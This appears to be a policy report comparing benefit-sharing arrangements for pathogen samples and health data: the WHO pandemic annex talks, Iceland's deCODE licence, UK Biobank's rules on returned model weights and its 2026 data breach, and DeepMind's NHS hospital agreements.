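After COVID-19, countries set out to extend the flu model to other pathogens. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left out its most contested part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). No country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished. At least 60 countries must then join before it takes effect (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*).

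In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a share of their vaccines, treatments and tests. The Independent Panel (2025), which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, describes this share as a target of 20% of real-time production. Manufacturers must donate at least 10% of production and should offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The agreement allows each manufacturer some flexibility, so the donated 10% is the only firm minimum. A company making 100 million doses a month would donate at least 10 million and aim to sell WHO another 10 million at affordable prices.

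Companies do not have to participate. The Africa Group and the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries, presented their draft contracts in December 2025. Zimbabwe, speaking for both groups, explained that participation would be voluntary but access would depend on accepting the contract, according to Third World Network, a campaign group that supports the groups' position. The arrangement therefore depends on how much companies need access through WHO.

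### Two designs for sharing sequences

The Africa Group and the European Union (EU) proposed rival designs in July 2026. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, points out that the two designs share many features. Both would use a laboratory network, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts, and both would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequence so that others could trace them. The table shows where they differ.

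| | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are kept | National, regional or recognised international nodes | Recognised databases, open or registered |
| Downloads | None | Yes, where the database allows them |
| Registration | Every user | Only in some databases |
| When a manufacturer signs a benefit contract | Before access | Before access, later or possibly never, as the supplying country chooses |

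Under *The Federated Model* (2026), a user would register once and send an analysis to the node that holds the data, which would run it and return only the results. The proposal puts the usual waiting time at 5 to 30 minutes and cites a European genomics project that already works this way across 22 countries. It would also require manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO to set aside 20% of production, half as a donation and half at cost, wherever the data came from. WHO would distribute the products according to need.

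African negotiators argue that only control over the data will make companies sign. Poorer countries shared samples and sequences quickly during COVID-19 but were among the last to get vaccines. *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the Caribbean states made the same complaint in July and said that voluntary measures wouldn't help them.

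The ban on downloads has a technical weakness, however. The results that may leave a node include "variant calls", which list the positions where a virus differs from a reference genome. Anyone with the reference can rebuild the sequence from a full list, and a flu genome is only about 13,500 letters long. A company making an mRNA vaccine also needs the exact sequence of the protein it is targeting, so it can't make the vaccine unless that sequence leaves the node. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan describe a less strict version in which the supplying country can permit downloads, which seems more workable.

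The proposal also claims that automated systems couldn't harvest data in bulk, yet it allows "model outputs" to leave the node. It doesn't specify whether these outputs could include the weights of a model that a company trained inside the node. This is the most important detail for a holder of health records, because the weights may carry most of the commercial value.

The EU starts from the fact that scientists already share sequences in many places. *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026) gives each supplying country three options: green gives users access with no benefit-sharing conditions, orange requires them to commit to signing a contract later, and red requires a signed contract first. Buder reports that the EU and other rich countries warn that demanding full contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and push users out of the system. According to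 Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026), the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the developing countries' demands a "transactional approach" that was unlikely to produce good results.

Third World Network's Sangeeta Shashikant told Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, that the green option fails the agreement's requirement to put access and benefit-sharing on an "equal footing". The orange option also looks weak, since Shashikant and Ramakrishnan found no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign. Letting each country choose is a further problem. If the same virus is circulating in three countries, two of which choose red and one green, a company can take the virus from the green country, and the other two gain nothing by being strict.

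Registration is a smaller dispute and should be easier to settle. Developing countries want every user of a database to identify themselves, because WHO can't pursue an anonymous company for doses. Supporters of open databases worry about delays and barriers for researchers, but asking for a name doesn't prevent a scientist from using the data the same day. GISAID, the database that many flu scientists use, already requires registration, and Shashikant and Ramakrishnan note that Germany has repeatedly described it as open access.

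In September 2026, nearly twenty years after withholding its own samples, Indonesia spoke for the Group for Equity in the argument over contracts. It defended the idea that each side should know in advance what the other has committed to, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, proposes in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) that countries' duty to share should begin only once a minimum number of manufacturers have joined. This would protect countries from supplying viruses to a system with hardly any companies in it.

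Knowledge Ecology International, whose 2023 paper explained the flu contract, thinks both camps rely on the wrong source of leverage. Its director, Love (2026), argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that companies can get pathogens elsewhere and that tracing which sequence went into which product may be impractical. Love proposes that governments instead impose the obligation when manufacturers seek approval for pandemic products and sell them. A manufacturer would have to show a binding agreement with WHO before it could register a vaccine, wherever it got the virus. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported that Pakistan answered the argument about getting pathogens elsewhere in November, saying that finding a sequence somewhere isn't the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

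Love's argument is stronger for companies that need only a sequence, because a single open copy is enough for them. But the plan depends on the governments with the largest markets, and many of them are also home to the manufacturers and have resisted strict terms. A regulator would also find it very hard to reject a working vaccine during a pandemic because of a missing contract, so companies would have to sign well before the pandemic began.

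### The talks in 2026

Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. It also asked them to develop legally binding contracts with WHO, which makes a purely voluntary system harder to defend. The negotiators still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would build on with each manufacturer.

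The session of 6 to 17 July ended without agreement on either design. WHO staff presented a third, which attracted little interest. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the close Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, asked for more work on products derived from shared sequences, so that companies couldn't use later innovation to escape the obligations. Otherwise, a vaccine maker could argue that its synthetic product contained nothing it had received from anyone.

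Talks in September turned to which pathogens the annex should cover. *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes growing agreement on combining a list of known pathogens with criteria for assessing new ones. Some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies without offering products in return at that stage. A developing-country delegate told Third World Network that their country couldn't accept a duty to share on those terms.

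The May decision allowed for a special Assembly in 2026 if negotiators finished early, but Buder found that people close to the talks thought this unlikely. At the end of the ninth session, held from 2 to 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target, which in effect ruled out a special Assembly that year. In early December 2026 the annex was still unfinished, and the promised 20% had no legal force.

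### What a holder of health records could copy

Flu companies pay partly because they need the network every year. Flu viruses keep changing, and WHO recommends new vaccine strains twice a year, so a company that lost the network's cooperation would soon have trouble updating its products. A company with a trained medical model has no such yearly need, though the model becomes less accurate as treatments and coding habits change. A health service could charge for yearly updates and for testing on recent patients' records, but a company satisfied with its existing model could decline both.

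The network also offers every company the same contract, so a manufacturer refused by one laboratory can't get easier terms from another. A national health service could, and probably should, set the same terms for all its hospitals, which a single hospital can't do. Even then, AI developers could turn to records from abroad. A model for predicting heart failure can be trained on Danish patients' records instead of English ones, whereas a vaccine maker needs the strain that is spreading.

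The annual contribution would be the easiest part to copy. Nobody has to trace a product to a sample, and a health service could divide the cost of its data platform among the companies that use it. However, the flu contribution covers only half of the network's costs. Flu vaccines sell for several billion dollars a year, so the US$28 million contribution is well under 1% of sales. A health service that copied the formula would get a reliable income but would recover none of the additional value of its data, and taxpayers would still pay for half of the platform.

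The menu of commitments might suit AI companies even better than it suits vaccine makers. A vaccine maker can't sell a dose it gives to WHO, but giving a health service free use of a model costs the developer little beyond computing and support, unless it replaces a large sale. The contract would need to cover later versions and models derived from the first, for the same reason that Algeria raised derived products in July.

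Love's proposal relies on governments' control over which vaccines companies may sell, and a public health service has similar leverage over AI companies when it buys their products. It could refuse to buy any model trained on patient records from any country unless the developer had signed a benefit-sharing contract. This would affect companies that had trained their models elsewhere, but only if they wanted to sell to the health service. It would work best where several products were competing. If only one model could do the job, refusing to buy it would deny patients a useful tool, so the developer would have less reason to sign.

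## Two population biobanks: deCODE in Iceland and UK Biobank

A population biobank, which links health data to biological samples from a large part of a country's people, is much harder to replace than a virus or a gene sequence, which drug makers can often get from several sources. Whoever controls a biobank should therefore be able to bargain for more. Iceland's parliament allowed one company, deCODE Genetics, to hold an exclusive licence to the whole nation's medical records, but the planned database never opened. UK Biobank, a charity, instead admits approved researchers from companies and universities on the same terms and takes no share of what they invent.

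### Iceland's exclusive licence

Kári Stefánsson, an Icelandic neurologist, founded deCODE in 1996 to look for genes that contribute to common diseases. Iceland suited the search because it had about 270,000 people, a public health service with records on nearly all of them, and family trees that went back centuries. If distant cousins had the same disease, researchers could look for stretches of DNA the cousins shared.

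The Health Sector Database Act of December 1998 allowed a licensed company to copy information from medical records across the health service into one encrypted database. deCODE received the licence in January 2000 and planned to link the records with genealogies and genetic data. *Informed Democratic Consent?* (2004) describes the licence as a 12-year exclusive right to build the database, maintain it and sell access to it. According to Start Up's *deCode's Delight*, Icelandic scientists would have full access, but only deCODE could profit from it.

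In return, deCODE agreed to pay for building the database and to give the health authorities free statistics from it. It would also pay the state 70 million krónur a year, then just under US$1 million, plus 6% of the database's profits up to another 70 million krónur. If $P$ is the annual profit in millions of krónur, the state's yearly income in millions would have been

$$70 + \min(0.06P,\ 70)$$

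The state's profit share would have reached its cap at a profit of about 1.17 billion krónur, or US$16 million. However much the database earned, the state would have received at most 140 million krónur a year, about US$7 per resident.

### Why the database never opened

The Act presumed consent and gave people six months to opt out. About 9,000 had done so by mid-June 1999 (Lewis, *Iceland's Public Supports Database, But Scientists Object*), and the number later rose to about 20,000, roughly 7% of the population. People who opted out after their data was transferred could keep new information out of the database but couldn't remove what was already there. Patients similarly can't take their records out of a trained model.

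Supporters argued that an elected parliament could consent on the nation's behalf after a long public debate. *Informed Democratic Consent?* argues that the Icelandic case is not a good example of such community consent and that the procedure was seriously flawed. Many Icelandic doctors were also dissatisfied with parliament's approval, and some refused to release records unless their patients agreed.

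A student, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, asked the health authorities to keep her dead father's records out of the database. They refused because the Act gave her no right to opt out for him. In November 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in her favour, reasoning that information about her father's hereditary traits could reveal something about her. It also found that encrypting identity numbers didn't guarantee privacy when the database would hold so much detail about each person, and that the Act lacked the safeguards the constitution required.

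By then the project had stalled. deCODE hadn't agreed terms with the main hospital, and the data protection authority was still examining the system's security. The company turned to volunteers. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Pioneering Icelandic Genetics Company Denied Approval for Data-Mining Plan* reports that more than 120,000 people, over a third of the population, gave DNA and clinical data. Asking people first was slower, but it gave deCODE enough data for many papers in leading journals.

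Consent remained a problem for people who hadn't volunteered. deCODE used the volunteers' DNA to estimate the genes of their relatives, and in some cases it could link those estimates to hospital records. The Scientist's *Nordic gene study requires consent* quotes Stefánsson's defence that these were "just conjectures about people, hypotheses". An AI company could say the same of a model that infers a diagnosis a patient never disclosed. The Supreme Court's reasoning supports the opposite view, since the court protected Guðmundsdóttir from inferences drawn from somebody else's record.

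### Free medicines and the sale to Amgen

The best-known promise to the Icelandic public came from a separate deal in February 1998, when the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay deCODE up to US$200 million over five years to search for genes behind 12 diseases. Icelanders would get any resulting medicines free, as Moran reported in the trade publication BioWorld. The two companies later worked on diagnostic tests, but no medicine from the alliance seems to have reached the market, so Roche had nothing to give away. Even if a drug had succeeded, free supplies would have cost Roche little because Iceland has so few patients.

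deCODE filed for bankruptcy in 2009. A group of venture investors bought its operations for about US$14 million, and in December 2012 the American drug company Amgen bought deCODE for US$415 million. Those investors made most of the gain, although they had also funded the company in between. Earlier shareholders, including many Icelanders who had bought during the boom around 2000, had already lost their money.

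The licence gave the Icelandic state no shares in the company and no right to a payment if the company was sold. Shares in the original company wouldn't have helped, because the bankruptcy would have wiped them out. A right to 5% of the price of any later sale, if it had survived the bankruptcy, would have brought in almost US$21 million, more than 20 years of the fixed fee.

After the sale, deCODE granted a new company, NextCODE Health, an exclusive licence to use its sequencing technology in clinical diagnosis. Drug Discovery News' *After deCODE, NextCODE* (2013) reports that NextCODE raised US$15 million from investors including Polaris Partners, which had also backed the purchase of deCODE out of bankruptcy. A Chinese company bought NextCODE for US$65 million in 2015. Iceland kept deCODE's research centre and its jobs in Reykjavík, and in 2020 deCODE tested tens of thousands of Icelanders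 for COVID-19 free of charge. These benefits depended on the company's goodwill and its decision to stay.

### What UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to

UK Biobank asked for consent from the start. Between 2006 and 2010, half a million people aged 40 to 69 answered questions about their lives, had physical measurements taken and gave blood and other samples. They agreed that researchers could follow their health through their medical records. According to UK Biobank's (2026) review of a data breach that April, they also agreed that academic and industrial researchers anywhere in the world could use the data on the same terms for health-related research in the public interest.

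UK Biobank's equal terms apply only to eligible applicants, who must have a record of legitimate health research and can't work from a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. UK Biobank also no longer accepts applications from insurance companies, according to Yale School of Public Health's *UK Biobank*. Press reports about insurers' use of the data had led 31 participants to withdraw.

UK Biobank has charged between £3,000 and £9,000 for a three-year project, depending on how much data the researchers need, plus computing costs. There have been about 5,000 projects so far, according to its 2025 annual report. If each had paid the top fee once, the total would be £45 million, less than a quarter of the cost of sequencing the participants' genomes. The fees help cover running costs and were never meant to capture the value of what researchers discover.

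The charity makes no claim on inventions either, unless the owner uses them to unreasonably restrict health research or access to care. Researchers must instead publish their findings and return their results, including derived variables, which are measurements calculated from the original data, such as the volume of a heart chamber in a scan. Other approved researchers can then use these results without repeating the work.

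A recent award shows how the duty to return results applies to publicly funded research. Sovereign AI, a UK government-backed programme, gave IMU Biosciences £1.57 million to profile immune cells in 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples, or about £20 a sample. The company plans to return the data to UK Biobank, according to EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026), so others will also be able to use the measurements the public paid for.

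### Early access for companies that paid

UK Biobank does give some companies exclusive access to data, but for months rather than years. In the largest project, four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) paid £100 million towards sequencing every participant's whole genome. The government research funder UKRI and the medical charity Wellcome paid another £100 million. The companies had exclusive access to the data for nine months after each stage. deCODE, by then part of Amgen, did about half of the sequencing in Reykjavík.

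Each company paid roughly £25 million for early access to data that cost £200 million to produce. They also got early use of the online platform that UK Biobank built with £20 million from Wellcome to analyse the genomes. UK Biobank records that the four companies could use the platform from late 2020 and everyone else from September 2021. When the full set of genomes came out in November 2023, more than 30,000 researchers from over 90 countries had registered to use the resource, according to UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*.

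UK Biobank has used the same arrangement in other projects. The American company Regeneron led an earlier project on the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, and several of its partners put in US$10 million each. In another project, 13 drug companies paid to measure nearly 3,000 proteins in the blood of about 54,000 participants, and UK Biobank released the results in 2023. A larger protein project, which 14 companies joined in 2025, aims to measure up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples.

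Nine months may be enough to gain a longer advantage, because a company that spots a promising drug target in that time can start work on a treatment and apply for a 20-year patent. But its consortium partners have the same data and are usually its competitors. For the public, this arrangement was a much better deal than Iceland's 12-year monopoly, because the companies paid at the start and everyone else got the data soon afterwards.

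### Delphi-2M and the rule on trained models

Delphi-2M is a model that predicts a person's future illnesses. Researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the German Cancer Research Center and Danish institutions published it in *Nature* in 2025. *TWICE*, a paper by Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) on a similar model for intensive care, says that Delphi-2M was trained on the records of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and covers more than 1,000 diseases.

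Like Epic's Comet, Delphi-2M predicts the next event in a person's history, but it does this by estimating a yearly rate $\lambda_i$ for each disease $i$. The chance that disease $i$ comes next, and the expected wait in years for the next diagnosis of any kind, are

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{expected wait} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Suppose a 60-year-old has a rate of 0.02 per year for diabetes and 0.18 for all other diagnoses combined. The rates add up to 0.2, so the model predicts a new diagnosis in about five years, with a 10% chance that it will be diabetes. After that diagnosis, the model recalculates every rate.

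Delphi-2M scored about 0.76 on average across diseases for UK Biobank participants it hadn't trained on. The measure is the same as for Comet, and 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored about 0.67 on the records of 1.9 million Danes, though the two tests weren't set up identically. Delphi-2M is therefore useful for estimating how much illness a population will have, but still weak for many individual predictions. UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier and better off than the average Briton, which limits how well their histories represent other people.

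The duty to return results covers a model like this. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers can own both a model's design and its weights, and can license the design as they like. But they must return any weights "derived from the UK Biobank data", which UK Biobank can then offer to other approved researchers. Neither the Cali Fund nor the flu framework gives a data supplier anything comparable.

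A developer may share a trained model with third parties if it produces only summaries, but not if it could reveal participants' records, generate equivalent records (real or synthetic) or otherwise substitute for the data. Delphi-2M can generate synthetic life histories, and its developers trained another model on them. Under this rule, its weights should go only to people with approved access to UK Biobank.

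Lyu and colleagues report that Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, has already used Delphi-2M's design to build a model called DT-Transformer from the records of 1.7 million of its own patients. The hospital group could do this without UK Biobank's records or Delphi-2M's weights, so it owed UK Biobank nothing.

The rule is weaker for companies that start with a large model of their own. Suppose a company uses UK Biobank data to adapt a ten-billion-weight model that it trained on hospital records from elsewhere. If every weight changes slightly, the company can argue that most of the result comes from its earlier work. It could also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. Returning the add-on would arguably satisfy the rule, but nobody could use it without the company's private model.

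Access to returned weights is also for research only, so an NHS trust that wanted to use the model to treat patients would still have to negotiate with its owner.

### Participants' data for sale

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the biobank. Most sold already public statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer de-identified participant data, including one that described health records for all 500,000 participants.

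UK Biobank traced the data to projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals' lead researchers said someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. The third case remains partly unexplained. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but it admits it can't independently verify what the hospitals told it.

Until 2024, researchers could download participants' data to their own computers. UK Biobank then blocked downloads of its original files but still let researchers download their results, and the exports showed that no system checked whether a "results" file contained individual records. Someone could alter the data slightly, save them as results and download them. An outside risk expert found that UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings, so the charity might never have known about them without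 the tip-off.

Older copies are a larger problem. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded data between 2012 and 2024, and about 700 institutions whose contracts have ended hadn't confirmed deleting their copies. Some researchers have also accidentally published participants' data with their computer code. UK Biobank says in its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* that such cases are rare and promises to identify them within 24 hours. The charity knows of no case in which someone re-identified a participant without that participant's help, but re-identification is harder to monitor when more copies exist.

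Campaigners also question who gets approval. medConfidential's *Consolidated biobank questions* (2026) examines several approved applicants, including Flying Troika, whose website describes "a pure AI driven research lab" that also does consulting. This raises a fair question about vetting, but it isn't evidence that the firm misused data.

One expert whose comments the Science Media Centre published praised the charity's review as comprehensive and candid, but medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* calls it neither comprehensive nor forensic. The review wasn't independent, because all five members of the review committee already sat on UK Biobank committees, and one chaired the committee that oversees access. It did disclose a good deal that embarrassed the charity, including the 700 missing confirmations.

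By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed that they were leaving because of the breach, or about one in 2,700 of those the charity could contact. Most volunteers evidently still accept the arrangement. Worried participants also have less reason to withdraw because doing so can't recall copies of the data that have already left the charity.

### Taking weights off the platform

UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April. Collins explained in *A message to our participants* that its first plan was a strict limit on the size of exported files. This limit could stop somebody from taking the main tables, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* puts at about 20 gigabytes. It would do little to stop them from taking a model such as Delphi-2M, whose roughly two million weights fit in a file of less than 10 megabytes.

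The review recommended stronger controls. It found "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data, and called for an urgent study of the risk. Sharing returned weights inside the platform adds little risk because approved users can already see the records, but once the weights leave the platform, UK Biobank can no longer control who prompts the model.

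Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads of results. A manual checking system with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. The review's timetable has the automated checker finished between April and June 2027. By the review's estimate, checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

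The reopening was delayed. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), the charity announced on 22 October that an outside security company had approved the platform, but that the charity was still waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that supply health records. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they may export from the platform.

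Under the announced plan, nobody can export weights in the first phase, but it is less clear what happens later. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* permits only summary results, such as aggregated statistics and graphs, and bars individual-level data. Model weights don't clearly belong to either category. The charity assumes in its AI rules that some trained models can go to third parties, so the checkers will probably have to judge whether each model could reproduce or imitate the records, which is much harder than looking for rows of patient data in a spreadsheet.

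Two other British research platforms have simpler rules. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets researchers train models inside the organisation's environment but not export them. UK LLC (2026), which holds data from long-running British health studies, doesn't let researchers bring models in or take them out. UK Biobank hopes that by the end of 2027 NHS England will accredit its platform as a secure data environment, a controlled system where approved users analyse records without taking them away.

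A ban on exporting models protects privacy and gives the record holder more bargaining power. If a company can use its model only on the holder's platform, the holder can charge for as long as the model is in use. This would give a biobank continuing leverage, similar to what the flu network has over vaccine makers each year. But doctors couldn't use a model in the clinic if it were confined to a research platform, and companies that want to sell products would train their models elsewhere.

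### Whether open access beats royalties

Open access to UK Biobank has led to 18,000 peer-reviewed papers by more than 22,000 researchers, according to its 2025 report. Competing companies also helped pay for data that everyone can now use, which they might not have done if the charity had demanded a share of their profits. Iceland granted deCODE an exclusive licence and had a claim on its profits, but received no profit share.

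This comparison makes open access look better than it should, though. Iceland's database never operated, so its failure shows the danger of taking a nation's records without consent and relying on one company, but not that a modest royalty would have driven researchers away from UK Biobank. The number of papers also measures research activity, and some papers will never affect anybody's health.

Critics of open access point out that equal terms favour those with more money. A £9,000 fee is negligible for a drug company, which can assign hundreds of specialists to the data, while a small university group may struggle to pay for the computing. If a company develops a medicine from the data, the NHS has no right to a discount, even though British patients supplied the records and British taxpayers helped pay for the resource. Large firms plausibly capture most of the commercial value, but nobody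 seems to have measured their share.

A 1% royalty on a single product earning £500 million a year would bring in £50 million over ten years, more than the £45 million upper estimate for all access fees. This royalty would be difficult to collect on a drug, because a UK Biobank finding is usually one clue among many and the company could dispute how much it mattered. A company would have much less room to dispute the importance of UK Biobank's data to a model trained entirely on that data.

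For small models, open access probably serves the public better. Delphi-2M is tiny by current standards, so another approved group could train its own version cheaply if the owner charged too much. That protection is weaker when a model also needs private records or computing power that only a few companies have. For those models, a royalty on sales or free use by the NHS would make more sense. A charge on anyone who sells a trained model, including universities, would be consistent with UK Biobank's promise to its volunteers that it would treat academic and commercial researchers alike.

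## DeepMind's agreements with the Royal Free and Moorfields hospitals

UK Biobank charges companies for access and requires them to return their results. Two NHS trusts in London instead agreed to take software from DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought in 2014. The Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients and got Streams, a phone app that warned doctors about failing kidneys. The trust had the app for six years at most. Moorfields Eye Hospital agreed to supply a million eye scans, and DeepMind later promised it free use of any product that came out of the work. Moorfields seems never to have received such a product, but it did get a cleaned and labelled database, which it owns.

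### The Royal Free's records and the Streams app

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors can often treat if they notice it in time. University College London had been using Royal Free data to develop a system to detect it. When that project ended in 2015, the university and the Royal Free approached DeepMind. The High Court's ruling in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), a patient's lawsuit, describes the deal in detail.

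In October 2015 the Royal Free trust redirected its live data feed to DeepMind and sent up to four years of past records. The feed produced a message whenever a patient arrived, left, changed wards or had a test. A message could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, along with test results and notes typed by staff. The trust also sent codes for earlier diagnoses and procedures. Nobody told the patients or gave them a chance to opt out. The Royal Free remained the data controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used and is legally responsible for that use.

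Streams went live in February 2017 on iPhones that only certain clinicians could use. It checked blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The app used fixed NHS rules to compare each result with the patient's earlier ones, and it sent an alert if, for example, the level had risen to one and a half times normal. It also showed the patient's test results and history on one screen, whereas clinicians had previously had to search several hospital systems for them.

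Streams applied the NHS's own rules rather than a trained AI model, and nothing in those rules was learned from the Royal Free's records. According to Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped develop the app, DeepMind built it with made-up patient data. Clinicians then tested it on roughly 200 to 300 real patients by comparing its alerts with their own findings. The other records were stored in the app's database, ready for use.

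DeepMind had wider plans, however. The 2015 agreement also covered diagnosis and decision support for many other conditions, and let the company anonymise records for approved research. A memorandum of January 2016 called the trust an "Anchor Partner", meaning a main development site for future projects. DeepMind also obtained ethical approval for a study that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury. It says it never pursued these plans with the Royal Free's data, and the patient's lawyers had no evidence that it did. The kidney model it published in 2019 was developed using the records of about 700,000 American veterans.

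The app helped staff while it was in use. DeepMind (2017) reported that some nurses thought it saved them up to two hours a day, and Hughes put the number of kidney alerts at about 52,000. Neither figure measures patient outcomes. Researchers who compared care before and after the launch found that staff recognised kidney injury faster, but found no significant improvement in recovery.

### The Information Commissioner's finding

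The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken that law. It criticised the trust for not adequately informing patients that it would use their data to test an app (*Royal Free*, 2017). The trust had relied on implied consent, which lets hospital staff share records to treat a patient without asking each time, but the ICO didn't accept that testing an app counted as treatment.

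The amount of data was also a problem. The kidney rules use no more than a year of blood tests, but the transfer included up to four years of data. The trust later told DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014, although doctors might want a longer history on the screen.

The ICO asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' information confidential in future trials, assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit. Science|Business' *UK regulator faults sharing of patient data in Google trial* (2017) noted that the ICO took no action against Google because the trust was the data controller. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data.

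The audit, by the law firm Linklaters, concluded in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence. The National Data Guardian, who advises the government on patient information, disagreed about the testing. The High Court later held that viewing a few hundred kidney patients' records during the tests was part of their care, but that transferring every patient's records about 16 months before the launch arguably wasn't.

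### How the Royal Free lost the app

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its Streams app and the team behind it would move to Google. The app had been free to the NHS until then, but DeepMind had said in June that it planned to charge for it later, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. The article added that Google could now sell Streams worldwide without owing the NHS anything. The app legally contained no NHS intellectual property, although DeepMind had refined it through use in NHS hospitals.

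The Royal Free stopped using Streams for kidney alerts around November 2019. Google confirmed in August 2021 that it was shutting the app down, days after news that it was breaking up its health division. Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that nearly all NHS trusts had stopped using the app by then. The Royal Free had stopped using it entirely by the end of January 2023.

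### Training a model on Moorfields' eye scans

Unlike the Royal Free agreement, the 2016 Moorfields agreement produced a trained model. It covered one million scans, and its terms protected patients better. *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology* reports that the scans were de-identified, that patients could opt out, and that the contract was non-exclusive and banned attempts to re-identify people or link the scans to other data. The hospital also told eye charities about the project early on.

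The scans came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which works like ultrasound but uses light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. Moorfields was producing thousands of scans a week, more than its specialists could read promptly, and some eye diseases destroy sight quickly if untreated.

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of two neural networks. The first turned a raw scan into a map of 15 classes, including healthy tissue, signs of disease and image faults. To train it, people labelled 877 scans by hand, marking only about three of the 128 slices in each. In total, this took roughly as much work as labelling 21 complete scans. The second network read these maps and recommended an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. It was trained on 14,884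 scans from 7,621 patients, paired with the correct diagnosis and referral decision.

The researchers tested the system on 997 other patients. They determined the correct answer for each patient from later records, which showed the final diagnosis. Four retina specialists and four optometrists assessed the same scans.

| | Wrong referral decisions |
|---|---|
| AI system | 5.5% |
| Best retina specialist | 6.7% |
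| Second-best retina specialist | 6.8% |

The difference between the system and these two specialists could be due to chance, but the system did significantly better than the other six experts. It never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent treatment. When the experts could also see a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes, as they would in a clinic, five of the eight performed about as well as the system. The study was strong evidence that the model could read Moorfields' scans, but it used past cases from one hospital group and didn't test whether patients would benefit.

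In a further experiment, the system got 46.6% of referrals wrong on images from another manufacturer's scanner. The researchers then retrained the first network with 152 hand-labelled scans from the new machine and left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. A company that already has a good model may therefore need very little data from the next hospital, which would then have much less to bargain with than Moorfields had in 2016.

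The labels were also scarcer than the scans. The second network was trained on 14,884 scans, equal to about 1.5% of the million in the agreement. DeepMind paid for much of the cleaning and labelling, but the final diagnoses existed only because Moorfields' staff had treated the patients and recorded what happened.

### Five free years that never began

When the study came out in August 2018, DeepMind (2018) said that Moorfields could use the system free for an initial five years at all 30 of its British hospitals and clinics, which treated 300,000 patients a year. The offer depended on successful clinical trials, and the system first had to be developed into a product and approved by regulators.

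The agreement moved to Google Health in September 2019. More than two years later, *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2022) described the model as a research tool used only at Moorfields. The researchers planned to test it on scans from 24 high-street opticians' practices around the country. The model would make a referral decision for each patient, but nobody would act on the decision.

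Sharma, Hussain and colleagues were still assessing the system's accuracy when they published their trial, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, in 2025, seven years after DeepMind's promise. There is no public sign that the system has become an approved product or guides routine care, so the promised five years of free use seem never to have started.

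### What each hospital kept

| | Royal Free | Moorfields |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data | No new research database that anyone has reported | A labelled database of eye scans, which it owns |
| Software | Streams, until January 2023 at the latest | No product for routine care |
| Skills | Experience of running an alert system | Experience of building and testing medical AI |
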